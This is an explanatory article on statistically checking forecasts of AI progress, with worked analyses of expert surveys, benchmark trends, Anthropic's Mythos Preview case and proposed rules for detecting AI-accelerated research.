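A typical respondent's range is one substitute, but it leaves out disagreement between respondents. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on earlier questions) and members of the public. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025) found that roughly half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from their uncertainty about their own answers, and roughly half from their disagreement with each other.

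If experts' central estimates are spread as widely as each expert's own forecast, and both spreads are roughly normal, the pooled distribution is about 1.4 times as wide as one expert's. A result drawn from the pooled distribution would then fall inside a typical expert's 80% range only about 64% of the time. A chart that uses the typical range would make the panel look overconfident even if it was well calibrated as a whole, so the pooled distribution is better for judging a panel.

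### Counting results outside the ranges

A count needs less information. An 80% range should miss one result in five, so if *n* questions are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of exactly *k* misses is

(*n* choose *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(*n*−*k*).

| Questions resolved | Expected misses | Misses needed for a signal at 5% | Chance of no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
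| 5 | 1 | 4 | 33% |
| 12 | 2.4 | 6 | 7% |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | 1% |

With five questions, the count of misses can detect only gross overconfidence. It can't detect ranges that are too wide, because a third of sound forecasters would have no misses either. Counting high and low misses separately helps to find bias. If the ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, a sound forecaster has a 21% chance of four or more misses in twelve questions, but only a 2.6% chance of four or more outcomes above the range.

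Forecasters who give several nested ranges, such as 50%, 80% and 95%, could count the misses for each, but because the counts overlap, the usual correction for multiple tests is too strict. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) recommends a single test instead. It converts each result's percentile in the forecast, written as a fraction *u*, into |2*u* − 1|, the width of the smallest central range that contains the result. It then checks whether these widths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This conversion treats the 5th and 95th percentiles as identical, so the test is good for checking widths but poor at detecting bias.

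### A dozen questions resolved in one year

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the best score at the end of the same year are far from independent. If one company releases an unusually strong model in November, it may set the record on most of the benchmarks at once and make the forecasts for all of them too low. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two numbers per model explain most of the variation in benchmark scores, which suggests that forecasts normally miss together in this way.

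If the *z* values of twelve questions have a correlation of 0.5 with one another because of a shared factor, the chance of six or more misses rises from 1.9% to about 11%, so six misses are no longer a signal. The average of the twelve carries as much information as 1.8 independent results. Asking about more benchmarks tells a forecaster more about that year, but very little more about how good the forecasts are in general. Averaging each year's *z* values and plotting one point a year, with limits that allow for the correlation, is safer.

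Adding respondents helps even less, because their forecasts are all checked against the same outcome. The largest set of resolved ranges on AI benchmarks comes from the survey in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025). Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 respondents forecast the best scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared their answers with the results.

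| Question | Score given to respondents | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
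| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |

For Cybench, 91 of 130 ranges contained the result, when 104 (80%) should have. Using a binomial test, one would conclude that the respondents were overconfident, because 91 is 2.8 standard deviations below expectation, and that they were significantly underconfident on SWE-bench Verified. Both conclusions are wrong, because all the ranges for a benchmark are opinions about one event. Over the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the result, which is close to the ideal 80%, but that figure is based on five related outcomes.

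### The 2025 survey

The median benchmark forecasts were good. Those for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and the only large miss was Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Raw percentages exaggerate some differences between the errors, though. The forecast was 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified and almost 13 points too low for OSWorld, but on the logit scale these errors were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.57. The Cybench forecast was 1.03 too low on that scale.

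Some of the accuracy was luck, because the near-perfect 40% combined forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced o3. The announcement came halfway through the survey, with a reported FrontierMath score of about 24%, far above the previous best of 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterward. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks and comes from Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher.

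Some of the Cybench error came from the survey itself. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for o1. If respondents had added the expected gain of 27 points to 45%, the median forecast would have been 72% and the error would have been halved. Epoch AI also noticed that many respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores, and that others had not extrapolated the trend.

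The survey's respondents were not representative of the field. Most came through AI Digest's posts and newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between that half and the more cautious half.

### Two panels of the Forecasting Research Institute

The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier study, a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, shows a clearer bias. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what AI later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. If each probability is the chance of progress at least that fast, it converts directly to a *z*.

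| Outcome | Superforecasters | *z* | Domain experts | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | +1.3 | 21.4% | +0.8 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | +1.5 | 25% | +0.7 |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | +0.8 | 43.5% | +0.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | +2.0 | 8.6% | +1.4 |

All eight values are positive. No benchmark result is a signal at 95%, and the Olympiad result barely is, only for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' average of 1.4 would be 2.8 standard errors above zero if the four outcomes were independent, but only 1.8 if their correlations were 0.5. With those correlations, the experts' average of 0.7 is within one standard error of zero. So the tournament is fairly good evidence that the superforecasters expected too little from AI, and weak evidence that the experts did.

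The participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Over all 38 resolved questions, neither individual forecasters nor the group median beat a rule that extrapolated the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to questions about rare events that didn't happen and quantities that moved slowly, but the result still supports keeping a frozen trend line on the chart next to the survey medians.

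In the LEAP surveys, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than the median forecast.

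The 33% result probably does show that the experts were too cautious, but it comes from a small test. A reader pointed out in a comment under the post that the hard subset had 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and a record is the best of many models' attempts, which makes a lucky score more likely. The measurement error of one score is about 12 percentage points, so a *z* computed from 33% would overstate how far off the experts were.

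In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast what the longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of that year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3 hours for the public, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

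The record can only rise, so the final result can't be lower than that measurement. One more doubling before the end of December would put it at 6.2 hours, almost twice the expert median. The public's median was already too low with more than seven months to go. A forecast of a maximum can therefore be shown to be too low before the year ends, but nobody can establish that it was too high until the year is over.

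### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario of how AI might reach superintelligence, with numerical predictions. The scenario gives a single path rather than ranges, so actual results can't be assigned percentiles within the forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) instead estimates how fast events were moving relative to the scenario, where 1 means on pace, and gives an overall figure of about 0.65.

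That number depends heavily on how the forecasters averaged. Averages over categories of prediction range from 0.58 to 0.66. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but seven of them concern computing power, which the forecasters consider less informative. A graphing error also complicates the time horizon comparison. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central path from their model and 0.66 times as fast as the path they had published. They had predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the $18 billion in the scenario.

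These choices were disclosed, but they were made after the results were known, and the pace of 0.65 has no standard error. A scenario can be charted only if it gives a range for each number and fixes the weights on the day of publication.

Later evidence instead pointed to faster progress. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that agentic coding (coding that AI systems carry out over many steps) had progressed faster than expected over three to five months. One author shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the other to 4.5. In November, METR reported on its investigation inside Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarised METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz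 considered this several months ahead of *AI 2027*. METR's estimate includes unreleased models, which a chart of public results can't contain.

### How much a few years can show about bias

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This order agrees with the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters were further off than experts, and with the early grades for *AI 2027*, which predicted very fast progress.

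A forecaster can be too low on benchmarks and too high on practical usefulness in the same year. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI show much shorter tasks than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend imply, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026. Cotra's 2025 forecasts erred the other way, somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on revenue.

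The 2022 tournament, the 2025 survey and the 2026 panel provide only about three independent results. Even if all three had come out too low, chance alone would produce three errors of the same sign 25% of the time, and the 2025 survey's benchmark medians were in fact nearly unbiased. Only the superforecasters' record comes close to statistical significance. Reviewers also tend to publish surprises first, so early results from a panel such as LEAP probably overstate its average error.

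These records also don't show whether a bias will last, because people change their forecasts after being wrong, unlike a frozen line. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters raised their expected impact of AI by 2040 by 0.39 levels on a ten-level scale in the nine months to spring 2026, about twice as much as experts. Adding the average past error to the next median could therefore overshoot, especially for the group whose past errors were largest.

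## What to do when a result falls outside the limits

A signal means that an error is larger than chance usually produces. The cause may be the measurement, one unusual AI model or the forecast itself, and each needs a different response. The forecaster first checks the score, then decides whether the change looks like a one-off jump or a new slope, and then looks for a cause. Finally, the forecaster keeps, revises or drops the forecast under a rule already in the dated note.

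The case of Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard these steps can be. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. It scored well above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dangerous capabilities, required the company to judge whether AI was speeding up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains Anthropic's reasoning, and later cards report what happened next.

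### Check the measurement

The forecaster should recompute the error using the same index edition, settings and dating rule as the baseline. Published scores can move by one to three points between editions, so this check alone can bring the result back within the limits. It also helps to check whether an independent measure shows the same change.

Anthropic scores its models on its internal version of ECI, which in April covered about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, so its score had wide error bars.

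Anthropic tested the result by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models to see how much the trend changed. It also ran a walk-forward analysis, which refits the whole index as of each past release date using only the data available then, to find out whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. Anthropic doesn't report how many past models did, which would have given a rough false-alarm rate. It does report that the size of the upward bend varied significantly with the data and method. It was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview's lead larger or smaller.

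The next two system cards provide a test of that concern. In April, Mythos Preview scored about 161, which was 5.8 points above the line through Anthropic's earlier models. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was 1.0 above the same line and about 4.5 points behind Mythos Preview. In May, Anthropic rescored both models on 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it had used for earlier launches. Mythos Preview fell nearly three points to 158.3, but Opus 4.7 scored 154.1, so the gap was still 4.2 points. A forecaster who compared Mythos Preview's May score with April's line would have seen the error shrink by almost half only because the benchmarks had changed.

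An outside measure also put Mythos Preview above trend, though only in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the model was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) on an index of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

The same analysis found that evaluators had tested two versions of Mythos Preview, an early internal checkpoint and the much stronger version that partners received in April. The early one was very close to GPT-5.5. Some of the public argument about whether Mythos Preview was a large advance came from people comparing different versions under one name. A forecaster should therefore confirm which version produced a surprising score before doing anything else with it.

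### Decide between a jump and a new slope

You need results from after a change to tell whether it was a jump or a faster pace of progress. When Epoch AI compared eight curves in April 2026 to study the effect of reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, it had more than a year of results from after their arrival.

Epoch AI compared the curves on four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code. For ECI, the expanding-window test, which scores each curve on later results, began with data up to June 2024. To check whether the top-ranked curve had won by luck, Epoch AI dropped single observations, or blocks of 10% of the daily data, and reran the ranking. Any curve that beat the top-ranked one in at least 5% of these trials also counted as one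 of the best.

Progress on three of the four measures had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Across those three, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast, so a forecaster who allowed for only a jump or only a new slope would have described the change wrongly. Other accelerating curves did well on individual measures, so the test supports a faster pace but doesn't establish how much faster.

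The WeirdML V2 index did not speed up, and a single straight line predicted it best. In that benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions, but adds that it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The three measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reward a model for correct ones during training. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. Someone who gets a signal on a combined index can compare the trends of its individual benchmarks. If only some have sped up, the new pace applies to those skills and may not carry over to others.

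Anthropic had far less evidence in April, because only one model was above the trend. Anthropic fitted two joined lines to its record models and calculated the slope ratio, as Ho and colleagues did. It used the highest-scoring configuration of each model and repeated the fit with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio varied widely, from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the break.

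| Break placed at | Slope before (points a year) | Slope after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

A fit of two joined lines can't represent a jump, so it turns one into a steep slope. If a single model is 5.8 points above an otherwise steady trend, it adds about 35 points a year to the slope when the break is two months earlier, and about 16 when the break is four and a half months earlier. A one-off jump would therefore explain a slope ratio that falls by more than half when the break moves back ten weeks. A lasting change of pace that began with Opus 4.5 would have raised Opus 4.6 as well. Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster pace would continue with later models.

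The results for later models are mixed. In its Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a trend of 13.6 points a year to its eight record models up to Opus 4.6, and placed Opus 4.7 within the trend's error bars. Opus 4.8 was also on the trend in May. In July, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Claude Mythos 5 a score of 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). Opus 5 was the first model of its class above the old trend. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive" and did not interpret it as a further change of slope.

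Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above the extended old line in April, Mythos 5 is about 4 points above it in June, and Opus 5 is about 3 points above it in late July. The shrinking gap suggests a jump followed by slower progress, since a faster pace would have widened it. But Anthropic refits the whole index for every system card, and the index shifted by nearly three points between April and May, as much as the gap appears to have shrunk. Three months of follow-up were too few to tell a one-time jump from a faster pace.

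Anthropic calculates the slope ratio using only models that advance the frontier. Opus 5 had the highest score Anthropic had ever measured, by 0.8 points, but Anthropic treated it as a non-frontier model because the difference from Mythos 5 was well within the error bars. This was sensible, but Anthropic made the judgement after seeing the result, so the dated note should include the minimum lead a model needs to count as a record.

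### Two rules for detecting a faster pace

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) proposed a fixed cut-off for the slope, intended as a single rule that would fit the policies of the three leading companies. OpenAI's critical threshold is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI. Google DeepMind refers to a substantial acceleration from historical rates but gives no number.

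The first two thresholds require the same amount of extra progress if "several months" means three. A year at twice the normal pace gives one extra year of progress. Three months at five times the normal pace also give an extra year, because each month gives four extra months. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose to signal when a company's progress has been at least five times as fast as its baseline for at least three months.

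For each new record model from a company, the rule takes the gain in score since an earlier record at least three months before, divides it by the time between the two, and compares this rate with a baseline rate *r*₀. The baseline has to cover a fixed period, because a steady acceleration would otherwise keep raising it and no break would ever appear. For Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues read the scores from the chart in Anthropic's system card. Opus 4.6 was two months old, so they used Opus 4.5, released 134 days before Mythos Preview, as the earlier record. For the baseline they used the rise from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

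(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year

(138 − 122) / 357 × 365 = 16.4 points a year

43.6 / 16.4 = 2.66

The ratio is below 5, so Mythos Preview did not trigger the rule. Without the three-month condition, the comparison with Opus 4.6 gives 3.29, which is also below 5.

These figures are rough, partly because the baseline rate rests on two models, whereas the proposal recommends fitting a line to a company's scores over time. With Anthropic's fitted slope of 13.6 instead of 16.4, the ratio would be 3.2. The ratio also depends on how models are dated. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to date each model from when it became available inside the company, because a company could delay a release to stay under the limit. Anthropic's staff began using a first version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. Combining that date with the public release date of Opus 4.5 would raise the ratio to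 3.9. No reasonable choice raises the ratio to 5, but together the choices change it by almost half its value.

Neither rule comes with a false-alarm rate, but a rough one can be estimated from the measurement error. Anthropic's July intervals imply a standard deviation of about 2 points for one model's score, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points if their errors are independent. The table shows how often error alone would produce a high ratio if progress were steady at 15.7 points a year and the rate were computed from two successive models.

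| Time between the two models | Ratio of 2 or more | Ratio of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 18% | 0.01% |
| 3 months | 8% | under 0.0001% |
| 4.5 months | 2% | under 0.0001% |

A slope ratio of 2 between models two months apart is weak evidence of a real change, while a ratio of 4.3 would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. Anthropic's fit uses more than two models, which reduces the noise in the earlier slope, but it also tries three breakpoints, which makes a large ratio more likely to occur by chance. Ho and colleagues' detector, which also uses a slope ratio, gave a false alarm in 38% of their simulated cases on average.

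By contrast, the five-times rule almost never gives a false alarm, but it misses very large changes. If progress tripled, the rate between two models three months apart would reach five times the baseline only about 0.3% of the time. In the worked example, a result at triple pace would have an even chance of crossing the frozen line's 95% limit after 1.2 months, and its strict 99.73% limit after 2.6 months. In the fastest three-month stretch of 2026, OpenAI's record models in the example improved at 1.6 times the baseline slope of 11.6 points a year. That was far below the rule's threshold, while the control chart gave three signals at 95%.

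That insensitivity is partly intentional. Anterola and colleagues present their rule as a minimum that every company should be able to accept when AI might be driving its own development, not as a check on whether a forecast still holds. It would be a mistake to treat the absence of a five-times alarm as evidence that nothing has changed.

| Rule | What it measures | Mythos Preview | False-alarm rate |
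|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's slope ratio | Slope after a break divided by slope before it | 1.86 to 4.3 | Not stated |
| Five-times rule | Rate over at least three months divided by a fixed baseline rate | 2.66, no signal | Not stated, but very low |
| Control chart | Distance from a frozen line | +5.8 points | Set beforehand through the limits |

Whether Mythos Preview's distance of 5.8 points above the line is a signal depends on how much the eight earlier models scatter around that line. The 95% limit for a baseline of eight models is 2.45 standard errors. If the line's own uncertainty adds about a quarter to the standard error, as it did for February in the worked example, a scatter of 1 point puts Mythos Preview 4.7 standard errors above the line, well outside the limit. With a scatter of 2 points, the size of the measurement error in July, it is 2.3 standard errors above, slightly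 inside the limit. Opus 4.7 is well inside the limits in both cases.

Unlike the other two rules, the chart needs a value for the scatter, but it also shows how strongly the conclusion depends on that value. Either ratio rule could be improved in the same way. If Anthropic published the slope ratio that its walk-forward analysis gave for each past model, readers could see how unusual 1.86 or 4.3 is.

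### Look for a cause

A control chart doesn't show why a model scored above the upper limit, but the reason matters for the forecast. If a company trains one much larger model, scores may jump once and then rise at the old pace. If AI systems are speeding up the research that produces them, the pace should keep increasing.

Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused a doubling of its pace and gave four reasons. The first was that human researchers had made the advances it could identify. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the part it can least substantiate in public, because the details are commercially sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information.

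The second reason was timing, since Mythos Preview could not have sped up its own development and any help from AI would have come from earlier models. This is true, but it rules out only Mythos Preview as a cause of the bend, and earlier models could still have contributed.

The third reason concerned productivity. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that they worked about four times as fast with Mythos Preview as without AI. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas at scale, so the company's overall progress does not rise by the same factor as their output. Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, and that reaching twice the speed would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

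Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a fourfold gain would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. The two estimates differ mainly in how much progress speeds up when researchers produce more. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, Greenblatt's figure implies a power of about 0.4, and a gain of between five and six times would double the pace. Anthropic's figure implies a power of about 0.19, which would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast today. The survey isn't strong enough evidence to settle which is right, because it was an informal, voluntary staff poll with 130 responses, and Anthropic warned against expecting reliable figures from quick reactions.

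Anthropic's fourth reason comes from following up several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that the exercise was biased because it checked only positive claims and did not look for contributions that staff had overlooked.

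Of the four, the interviews bear most directly on the cause, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic based its threshold decision mainly on its daily experience that the model was not close to replacing its research staff, rather than on any of the four. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

Outsiders suggested more ordinary explanations. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* treats Opus 4.7's return to the trend line as evidence that Mythos Preview was above it because of its extra size. He also suspects that Anthropic waited longer to evaluate Mythos Preview than its other models, which would place its score too late on the chart and make the gap look smaller than it was. Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the scale of the public index, with help from a Claude model, and found a less impressive jump. At least one of his converted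 scores doesn't match the public figure, so his result is weak.

Model size is a plausible explanation for the gap, and the forecaster can partly test it. Mythos Preview belongs to a new class of models larger than Opus. If size explains the gap, models in the old class should stay near the old line, and models in the new class should follow a line parallel to it. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 fit this pattern, but Opus 5 does not, since it reached the level of Mythos 5 within two months. Opus 5 may have benefited from techniques that Anthropic first used in the larger class. If so, the jump spread to the smaller models and lasted.

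Anterola and colleagues also suggest checking whether progress on benchmarks of AI research has sped up, and whether the inputs have changed. A sudden rise in the computing power used for training or experiments could explain a bend in the trend even if AI did not speed up the research. They argue that a faster pace deserves a response whatever its cause, since defences against misuse have less time to adapt.

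Epoch AI's study of cybersecurity shows why inputs need checking. The number of serious software flaws reported by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after they gained access to Mythos Preview. The rise may reflect greater spending as well as a more capable model, because Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws. Epoch AI notes that earlier models with the same budget might have found many of the same ones. In curl, a heavily audited software library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and made four false reports.

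### Keep, revise or drop the forecast

By this point the forecaster has a view of the measurement, the shape of the change and its cause, often with little confidence in any of them. Writing a rule before any result falls outside the limits prevents the forecaster's preferences from determining the response. A simple rule assigns one action to each diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | Forecast | New baseline |
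|---|---|---|
| The score is wrong or not comparable | Keep | None; correct or remove the point and record why |
| One unusual result, with later results back near the line | Keep | None |
| A lasting jump | Keep the slope and raise the level | Old slope, with the level set by results after the change |
| A new slope | Drop and replace | Only results after the change |
| Too early to tell | Keep the old line and publish the alternatives beside it | Wait for the number of results named in the note |

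In the worked example, the last row applies. The CUSUM was last at zero in February 2026, so a new baseline would begin with GPT-5.4 Pro in March. A line fitted to the four records from March to September has a slope of 17.6 points a year (95% interval 10 to 25). The interval includes the old slope of 11.6, so we can't yet conclude that the pace has changed.

The old line gives a forecast of 174 for 3 September 2027. Adding a lasting jump of 3.5 points raises it to 177.5, and the line fitted to four results gives about 185, with 95% limits from 175 to 194. A forecaster who replaced the old line with this one in September 2026 would have raised the September 2027 forecast by 11 points based on four models. Publishing all three forecasts, with the evidence for each, is more honest than choosing one.

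Two or three more records might be enough to choose between the jump and the faster pace described in the section on runs of errors. Their forecasts for January 2027 differ by 3.5 points, about 2.2 times the standard error of a new result. At the recent rate, the forecaster would have to wait until about April 2027 to fit a new baseline with eight results, as many as the old one had. A self-starting chart could begin with the fourth result after the change, but its first limits would be very wide.

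Forecasters should not use the result that caused the signal to measure the size of the change. An error is more likely to cross a limit when chance has pushed it in the same direction as the real shift. If the true shift is one standard error and the limit is at 2.45, the errors that cross the upper limit average 2.9 standard errors, nearly three times the true shift. Results after the signal don't have this bias. It may partly explain the drop from 5.8 points for Mythos Preview to 1.0 for Opus 4.7 nine days later, although the two models also differ in size.

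The note should limit how often the forecaster can refit the forecast. With 95% limits and seven records a year, a sound forecast gives a false alarm about once every three years. A forecaster who refitted after each one would keep replacing good forecasts with noisier ones based on fewer results. Requiring a second signal, from a later result or another measure such as METR's time horizon, prevents most of these unnecessary refits but delays justified changes by a few months.

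A dropped forecast should stay on the record with its errors. If the example's line were dropped in September 2026, its last recorded error would be +4.6 points, or about five months of progress at the forecast pace. The replacement would start with no errors, and anyone who compared the two charts without knowing that history would conclude that the new forecast was better.
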